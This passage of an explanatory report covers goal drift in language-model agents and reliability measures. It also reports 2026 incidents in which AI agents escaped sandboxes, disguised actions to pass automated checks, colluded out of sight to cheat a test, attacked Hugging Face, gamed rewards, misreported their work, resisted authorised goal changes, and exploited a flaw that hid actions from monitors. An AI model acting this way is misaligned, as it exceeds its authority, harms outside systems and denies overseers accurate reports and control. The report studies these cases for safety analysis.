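An agent can drift from a goal only if it had that goal to begin with. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. The experiments on drift avoid this problem by measuring behaviour against an instruction, but they do not show whether models have lasting preferences of their own.

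Some evidence suggests that such preferences are weak. Hägele and colleagues, who split model errors into consistent and erratic parts, asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected many times and got a different answer almost every time. This suggests that Sonnet 4, at least, has no firm preference about shutdown. In the trading experiments, Arike and colleagues could push models from profit to low emissions and also from low emissions to profit, so a fixed preference for one goal cannot explain all the drift.

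Training seems to leave some lasting tendencies. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show. For example, an email about helping pensioners influenced the agents more than a blunt demand did. The models also drifted further from the goal of profit than from the goal of low emissions, although the researchers could not tell whether this reflected the models' own leanings or differences in the strength of the messages.

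Hägele and colleagues also studied a case where the goal was clear. They trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their consistent error fell faster than their erratic error, meaning that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

Averaging can reduce erratic error when it is easy to produce several answers. On science questions, averaging answers from the same model divided the variance by the number of answers, so four answers cut it to a quarter, but the consistent error did not change. A firm cannot average four payments to a supplier, because each one takes effect as soon as the agent makes it. An agent whose actions are hard to undo must avoid or correct its errors as it goes.

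### Time horizons and the failure-rate calculation

The most widely used measure of how well agents handle long tasks is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation group METR. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, not by how long the agent can run. The measure counts every kind of failure, including lack of ability, so a short horizon does not by itself show that an agent drifted from its goal.

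*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, suggested a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

success = 2^(−t/H)

where H is the 50% horizon. The agent completes half the tasks of length H and a quarter of those twice as long. To find the 80% horizon, set success to 0.8 and solve for t:

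t = H × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32H

Using its original set of tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes. A constant rate would also mean that the agent fails about 6% of 27-minute tasks, whereas METR's estimate is 20%.

This gap was smaller in earlier models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found that their 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons. The ratio was nearly eleven for Claude Opus 4.5, and it would be about three if the failure rate were constant.

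METR fits a more flexible curve, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out. The horizon at any success rate p is

horizon at p = H × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where a smaller β means that success falls more gradually as tasks get longer. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58. With that value, the agent would complete about 31% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under a constant failure rate. So the gap means that the agent is worse at short tasks than the simple model predicts, but better at very long ones.

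The first of at least two explanations is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because they make their worst mistakes at the start by misreading what the task requires. Ord now favours this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data and found a declining failure rate for every model. If Ord is right, gradual goal drift is unlikely to be the main reason agents fail these tasks, because drift should make failure more likely later on.

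The second explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks of any length are easy and an agent never fails on them. On the other half, it fails at a constant rate that gives it a 50% horizon of 37 minutes on those tasks. It would complete 80% of all 27-minute tasks (all of the easy half and 60% of the hard half) and 50% of all 289-minute tasks (all of the easy half and almost none of the hard half). These results match both figures for Claude Opus 4.5, even though the agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task.

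*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so the curve cannot show how its failure rate changes.

Repeating the same tasks helps show whether failures are random or depend on the task. In the example above, the chance that two attempts at a 289-minute task both succeed is 50%, because the agent always solves the same easy half. If all tasks were equally hard, it would be 25%. An analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites found that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Success therefore depends a lot on the task, which suggests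 that many failures reflect a lack of ability rather than a random loss of direction.

These repeated runs also count against Ord's revised view. For the five leading models in METR's original data, Zhao rejects a failure rate that stays constant or falls on average, though only under assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In METR's revised data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The failure rate could also appear to rise because human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI system. To settle this, researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths.

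*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to that design by varying length within families of similar tasks, over 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a success rate that fell by a constant proportion with each added step. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. Ord's original model may therefore describe tasks of a single kind fairly well, even if it does not fit METR's mixture of many kinds.

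The meaning of an 80% horizon is open to dispute. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes a task of average difficulty for its length from a task picked at random. For a model that a commenter takes to be Claude Opus 4.5, the post estimates a horizon of about 110 minutes for the average task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's figure in that exchange is 42 minutes. A few very hard tasks can greatly lower the random-task figure.

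Businesses often need much more than 80% reliability. In the last section's example, an agent that paid suppliers had to behave acceptably about 99% of the time before a firm could leave it unsupervised. Ord reports that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of twenty. The data therefore don't establish how long an agent can work at the standard such jobs require.

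The 50% horizons have kept growing. By May 2026, METR had estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March 2026, so its earlier estimates, including those for Claude Opus 4.5, are not exactly comparable with later ones.

### Attempts to keep agents on course

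A supervising AI system can correct some of another agent's drift while that agent is still working. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a "steering agent" to watch another agent's progress. At each step, the steering agent quickly estimates whether stepping in would change the outcome. If that seems likely enough, it reasons at greater length and writes a correction. The researchers trained it by restarting tasks from the same point with and without a correction and comparing the results.

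On seven sets of search questions, the trained supervisor raised performance by 6.66 points while intervening less than once per task on average. Intervening as often as possible raised the gain to 17.11 points. An untrained supervisor added only 1.84 points to a single agent and made a team of five agents worse, whereas the trained one improved the team by 5.34 points.

Shen and colleagues use "goal drift" broadly. In one of their examples, an agent finds the actress it needed, then searches three more times for information about a film. Correcting this kind of drift saves time and prevents mistakes, but the experiment does not show that a supervisor could restrain an agent that was exceeding its authority.

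Developers may also be able to detect that an agent is about to fail. *Goal-Drift Probes* describes simple classifiers that use the internal activity of a small language model to predict failure three steps ahead as it carries out tasks in a simulated household. They scored 0.989, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method may work less well on larger models and messier tasks, and it needs access to a model's internals, which most customers don't have.

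AI systems may speed up this kind of work. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, automated researchers mitigated ten targeted alignment failures. This result is encouraging for problems that people can specify in advance. Slow drift during a long task is harder, because someone has to notice it before anyone can target it.

### When the stable goal is the wrong one

Drift, incoherence and a stable wrong goal can produce the same bad result, but they look different across repeated runs. Suppose an agent is told to buy only low-emission shares. A drifting agent starts with the right shares and gradually buys more of the wrong ones. An incoherent agent buys different wrong shares in each run, with no common pattern. An agent with a stable wrong goal, such as maximising profit whatever its instructions, buys high-emission shares from the first quarter in every run. Reminders and better memory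 help with drift, and averaging or error correction helps with incoherence. These remedies would not help with a stable wrong goal, and could make the agent better at pursuing it.

That matters because the same improvement that lets an agent finish a long audit would also let it finish a long deception. Under the failure-rate formula, an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would complete a harmful plan that takes a skilled person 40 hours about 0.4% of the time, while an agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete it half the time. Menon and colleagues note that agents' inability to hold a goal for long currently limits the risk of deception and manipulation. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became increasingly erratic, but this provides little reassurance about this danger because they believe the training objective in their tasks matched what people wanted.

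Goal stability therefore needs to be paired with corrigibility, which is a system's acceptance of correction, limits and shutdown by the people responsible for it. The trading simulation suggests that an agent can have stable goals without being corrigible. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both held firm against 30 quarters of emails and news articles from people with no authority to change the goal, but they also consistently failed to adopt the new goal when it came from people who had that authority. They may not have registered the change, or they may have given more weight to their own record.

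## Incidents and withheld releases in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had gone beyond their instructions on real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their work afterwards, and OpenAI cancelled a planned release. When a developer holds back a model because of its behaviour, alignment has limited that model's use, so these cases give more direct evidence than surveys or simulations of whether alignment limits AI's spread. But most of the cases also involved human mistakes, such as leaving a test connected to the internet, and some of the pauses were more to repair test systems than models.

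### OpenAI's long-running model

One of these pauses concerned an OpenAI model that was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes the company's internal trial of the model. In one test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI told it to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but the benchmark's public rules told entrants to post them on GitHub. The model followed the public rules and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to block outside access, where earlier models had given up.

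The contradictory instructions may explain why the model tried to post on GitHub, but not why it bypassed a barrier to do so. In another task, an automated check blocked the model from recovering other systems' private solutions, and the model disguised what it was doing to get past the check. It openly told its user about this, so it was not deceiving the user, but it still exceeded its authority.

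OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This decline resembles the loss of goal stability seen in the simulations, and here training reduced it. Forgetting does not explain every failure, though, because a model that describes how it is avoiding a check still remembers the check.

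When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It had restored limited access several weeks before it published the account. Alignment delayed a deployment in this case, but only a small, internal one.

### The Hugging Face attack

On the day that account appeared, OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be behind a much larger breach. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward. OpenAI's public statement came five days after Hugging Face's, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

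The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit a given weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised joint projects to cheat on the test. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They report that about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available with more safeguards.

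After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. This differs from Fortune's (2026) earlier account, published in July, that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly.

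Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way. They had already worked out the answers another way, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject improperly obtained answers. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they had. OpenAI's technical report describes the motive more simply, as an attempt to find the solutions online.

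Bad tasks made this much more likely. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. On average, an unsolved task therefore came up about 47 times as often as one of the others. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

The conduct still counts as misaligned by the 2021 test described earlier, which asks whether a system could tell what its user wanted and could have done it. The agents' own reasoning shows they knew the attack was out of bounds. Many could not have solved their task, but all could have left Hugging Face alone. OpenAI also calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. It is less clear whether the agents drifted. OpenAI says messages from other agents made them deviate from their goal, which resembles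 the experiments in which one agent picked up another's drift. But the agents sought a passing score throughout, which looks more like a stable wrong goal than drift.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's report lists several occasions on which people could have stepped in. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for each other in a shared software service, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were communicating in the same way, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service, and investigators found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed that route and restarted its tests on 7 July, but the leaders of the response had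 not understood the significance of the messages. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its monitoring did not end the attack. Most of the agents stopped on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's own alert.

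On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. OpenAI had never planned to release the research model, so its customers did not lose access to anything.

Training was also partly responsible for the agents' conduct. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and some of its training tasks had accidentally rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent that was supposed to rebuild a program without seeing it found a way to copy the original and earned a reward. OpenAI's review found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the model.

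Customers would probably have seen less of this behaviour. OpenAI had switched off many safeguards to measure what the models could do, and its preliminary experiments suggest that the instructions and software in its products can reduce the tendency to attack forbidden systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran those experiments on its own products afterwards, so the figure needs independent confirmation. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

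### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models did not have to break out of their test environment, because an outside evaluator had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. In one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

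A model has at least a partial excuse for attacking a target if it was told to do so and told that it was in a simulation. Anthropic still faults its models because they may have explained away signs that the systems were real, which it calls motivated reasoning, and because they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had not yet established how much the models knew. Another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, is harder to blame on a faulty setup. Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access.

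Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal tests too. For several weeks it also paused its riskier training environments, the practice tasks on which developers reward a model for success. By 31 August it had resumed the tests and most of the training, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for review. Anthropic did not report withholding any product.

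The company had already paused for similar reasons earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month, because staff were creating them faster than its systems could check them, and the company flagged over 10% of them for problems. Alignment slowed the company in these cases too, although few customers would have noticed the delays.

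Anthropic also tested a possible cause by deliberately training a model on 80 of its real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of the training, so it is stronger evidence about causes than any of the incidents. It suggests that badly made training tasks can produce conduct like that seen in the summer, though Anthropic does not claim they were the only cause.

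### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected training run and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company fixed.

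OpenAI's reason for restarting training was therefore better containment and monitoring. In the statement The Tribune quotes, it did not claim that the models had become less inclined to escape. The containment may also be incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a METR and Redwood review earlier in the year found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

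By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In one known case, an experimental model accessed an Australian health system database. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) mentions the case but does not explain how the model got in or what its instructions were, so the article gives no basis for dividing responsibility.

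The clearest example of alignment stopping a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, Rai's main subject. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to launch the model in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

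The model was also less likely to give up on a hard task, a failing Jain called "model laziness". According to Digital Trends, she told the Wall Street Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The long-running model had posed the same problem. An agent needs to persist through obstacles to be of much use for long tasks, but if it tries every way past them, it will sometimes bypass a restriction it should have obeyed.

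OpenAI is still working on the underlying model, and the loss to customers was modest because the cancelled release was an upgrade. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two related models the week before the cancellation.

### Dividing responsibility between models and people

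In most of these cases, harm required both a model that overstepped and people who gave it the opportunity. Either a better-behaved model or a properly sealed test would have prevented the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, so dividing responsibility by percentage makes little sense. The table lists what each side contributed.

| Case | The model's conduct | Human failings | What stopped |
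|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Left its sandbox and evaded a check | Tests missed the behaviour; the sandbox had a weakness | Internal use, until OpenAI restored limited access |
| Hugging Face attack | About 700 agents joined an attack they knew was out of bounds | Impossible tasks, rewards for cheating, weak isolation, missed warnings | The research model and its derivatives |
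| Anthropic's three July incidents | Disregarded possible signs that targets were real; acted recklessly | Internet left on by mistake; misleading instructions | Some tests and training environments, mostly for weeks |
| Australian health database | Accessed the database | Unknown | No separate halt reported |
| OpenAI's September incident | Used an error to reach the internet | The configuration error | Training and tool use of the most capable models, for 11 days |
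| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeded its scope and misreported its work | None reported | The public release |

The columns for the model's conduct and human failings overlap because developers' rewards helped teach the models some of this conduct. A person who breaks into an office through an unlocked door is responsible for the burglary, even if the owner forgot to lock it. It is harder to hold a model responsible if its developer rewarded it in practice for going through unlocked doors.

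The independent evidence also covers the agents better than the people at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its response, so most of what is known about its human failings comes from OpenAI itself. The company could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. Because they had too much material to read themselves, they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and they cannot rule out that it misled them.

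### How common such conduct is

These cases cannot show how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published the number of runs in which they could have. In the Hugging Face attack, the rate depends heavily on which agents are counted as having had the chance. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, which suggests a rare fault. But over 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for some hours took part, which suggests that almost any of these agents would join in once it had the chance.

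OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. According to its own report, however, all three had already occurred together in training in May, which weakens that description. The list of more than 100 organisations suggests that unauthorised activity in general was not rare, but the rate can't be calculated without a count of runs.

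The known cases are also not a random sample. The Hugging Face attack became public because the victim noticed it, and Anthropic found its three incidents only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. A company that looks harder will report more incidents even if its models behave no worse. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log them systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigation. The record also leaves out successful releases and quietly delayed ones, so it is weak evidence of how often a model's release depends on alignment.

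### Whether alignment now limits the most capable systems

The case that alignment limits AI's spread rests mainly on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI would presumably have released the model in October if it had stayed within its authorised scope and reported its work accurately. Alignment was therefore close to a binding constraint, at least for this product. The tension between persistence and staying within limits also suggests that the constraint could tighten as agents take on longer tasks. The companies also lost research time with each pause, which may have delayed later models.

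The opposing view is that these were short interruptions at two companies. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, most of Anthropic's training pauses ended within weeks, and new models kept appearing. Firms' use of AI continued to grow, and most firms that didn't use it had other reasons.

Both views can be right, because the first is about the most capable agents and the second is about AI in general use. It is harder to tell whether even the leading developers were waiting for better alignment or only for better security. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists changes to containment, monitoring and rules for outside testers as well as to the models themselves, and OpenAI's September pause ended after repairs to its systems. If alignment is the real limit, some halts should continue after such repairs are finished. GPT-6.1 Astra is the only product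 intended for customers that is known to have been held back in this way.

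## Theories of why institutions could fail even with aligned AI

Even if developers fixed the faults behind the halts of 2026 and every AI system did what its developers and users intended, people could still end up worse off. A president who wanted to cancel an election would have capable and obedient AI systems to help, and a company that feared its rivals could still cut its testing short. Four theories explain how institutions might fail in such a world. They rest on different premises, so a successful objection to one may not apply to another.

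### Competition between developers

The general idea is older than modern AI. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that large groups often fail to provide things all their members want, because each member benefits whether or not they contribute. Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" applied similar reasoning to competition in general, arguing that when giving up something valuable brings an advantage, competitors who keep it lose to those who give it up, even if everyone would rather have kept it.

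A game with two AI developers, A and B, shows how this works. Each can race, or pace itself by slowing down enough to test its systems properly. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing is therefore better for each, whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paced.

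The result can change if the developers face the same choice round after round. Let d be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one. Each developer paces until it catches the other racing, then races forever. If cheating goes unnoticed for k rounds, a cheater gets 4 in each of those rounds and 2 in every later one. The total values are

pacing = 3/(1 − d)

cheating = (4 − 2d^k)/(1 − d)

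so pacing holds if

d^k ≥ 0.5

At d = 0.9, six rounds give 0.53 and seven give 0.48, so each developer must detect cheating within six rounds. If a round lasted a month, inspectors would have six months. More patient developers could manage with slower inspections, since the limit at d = 0.99 is 68 rounds.

The developers in this game have no authority above them, so they enforce the bargain themselves and use verification to decide when. Verification makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both developers will still race if each expects the other to. If retaliation is permanent, one false alarm also ends the bargain for good. The developers could instead punish cheating for 12 rounds, but at d = 0.9 they would then have to detect it within five rounds.

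The bargain fails if winning once ends the game. Suppose a cheater has a chance q of using its k undetected rounds to build a lead so large that nobody can retaliate, after which it gets 4 forever. Pacing then holds only if

d^k(1 − q) ≥ 0.5

At d = 0.9, with detection after six rounds, a 6% chance of a permanent win is enough to make cheating worthwhile. With detection after one round, the chance must exceed about 44%. If a permanent win is certain, the bargain fails however patient the parties are. Whether verification could replace a ruler therefore depends heavily on how quickly a lead in AI becomes permanent, which nobody knows.

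### Ostrom's self-governed commons

People have kept bargains of this kind without a ruler. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation water, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The rule was easy to enforce because cows are easy to count. On some Spanish irrigation canals, farmers take turns drawing water, so the next farmer in line has a good reason to check that the one ahead stops on time.

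Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements tended to share eight features:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules fit local conditions.
- The people who live under the rules can help change them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes cheaply.
- Outside authorities let the users organise themselves.
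- In large systems, small groups manage local matters within larger groups.

AI developers could meet some of these conditions. Few companies can train the most capable models, so it is fairly clear who would have to take part. Penalties that start small would also do less harm after a false alarm than permanent retaliation would.

Other conditions would be harder to meet. Ostrom chose small cases, each within one country and involving between 50 and 15,000 people who depended heavily on the resource. A farmer who took too much water could not use it to gain permanent control of the valley. AI also changes quickly, so a rule that fits this year's models may not fit next year's. Ostrom's cases refute the claim that shared resources always need a ruler or private owners, but they are weaker evidence about rival states. The mixed record of treaties is a closer comparison there.

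### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom makes a stronger argument for central authority in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

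Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems when national security is at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, with many acting largely out of self-interest and a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

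He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | A nuclear attack can destroy the enemy's ability to strike back | Strong global governance |
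| 2b, "worse global warming" | Many people gain from small harms that add up to a disaster | The planet warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Strong global governance, sometimes with better policing |
| 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology carries a hidden risk that even well-coordinated users misjudge | A physics experiment destroys the planet | More caution, though it may not be enough |

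Bostrom argues for global governance by ruling out other general solutions. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would help little against easy nukes. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, would cause mass destruction if they could, whatever the penalty. Halving that number would still leave thousands, and Bostrom suggests it would reduce this type of risk by only 5% or 10%. Secrecy fails once other scientists make the same discovery.

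The remaining options are extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates the first by imagining everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI systems watch for suspicious behaviour. Global governance would still be necessary because some states might refuse to police their citizens and others might themselves start a catastrophic war. He also argues that the world may not be able to wait for clear evidence of a black ball, because agreements between states can take decades and a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond.

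AI development could create a Type 2a vulnerability. Competition might force a leading developer either to launch its system before it is safe or to lose its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. This resembles the version of the race game in which a single win can end the race.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, the world has a reason to strengthen global governance, but he does not claim that this reason outweighs the dangers of doing so. The governing institution would need power only over problems that could devastate civilisation. It would not have to be legitimate to serve this purpose, since one dominant superpower could do so, and it would not have to be an AI system.

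### Resilience instead of central control

A world government would also be a single point of failure. Bostrom acknowledges that a harmful ideology or interest group could capture it and block later improvements. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who describe AI as a normal technology, have a similar concern about restricting AI to a few trusted actors. They prefer resilience, which means building many separate defences so that society can withstand accidents and misuse.

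These defences could include better outbreak monitoring and air filters against a dangerous virus. Bostrom also supports such measures. He recommends delaying dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, and suggests that anyone trying to make the world safer might start with partial solutions. But he objects that partial solutions cover only some black balls. Good air filters would not stop a nuclear bomb, and there may never be an adequate defence against one. Resilience is therefore a strong reply where defence is possible, but not where a single successful attack could kill billions.

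Layered defences also depend on each one failing independently. Three independent safeguards that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand. If all three relied on the same AI model and shared its blind spots, they could together miss nearly one in ten. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that systems built on humans are less likely to fail together. Replacing many officials with copies of one model could make a government less resilient even if each copy made fewer mistakes than an official.

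### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control of their future without any black ball. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known version of this argument. It uses "alignment" more broadly than this report does, applying it to economies, cultures and states as well as AI systems. A state is aligned in this sense to the extent that it gives people what they want.

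Their argument has six steps:

1. The large systems that people live in now serve them fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, and also because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
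5. Harm spreads between systems, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. Enough harm of this kind would leave people permanently unable to command resources or affect what happens to them.

The second step matters most because it concerns a protection people rarely notice. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reasons to educate people and avoid provoking them too much. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded mainly by oil, which depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI systems as police could become even more independent of its people.

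The economy has a similar protection. Workers receive about 60% of American output as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so workers' wages help determine what firms produce. If AI did nearly all the work, government payments to everyone could replace the lost wages but would not restore people's influence, because citizens would depend on the state for money and the state would no longer need their taxes.

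Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of economic and political power shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and materials.

People might let this happen because competition pushes firms and states to hand decisions to AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions may treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck. Each time institutions bypass people, those people lose some of the expertise and standing needed to challenge later decisions. Eventually people may keep their votes and official titles but have little real power.

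None of this requires a misaligned AI system. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows how helping one person can harm another, using a simulation in which an AI assistant helps a user in a simple grid world that also contains a bystander. Without malicious intent, the assistant reduced the bystander's "empowerment", meaning the ability to control the surroundings, in 27% to 96% of environments, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective. Some of this harm may therefore be a design problem that developers can fix, though a grid world is far simpler than an economy.

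### Whether people would resist

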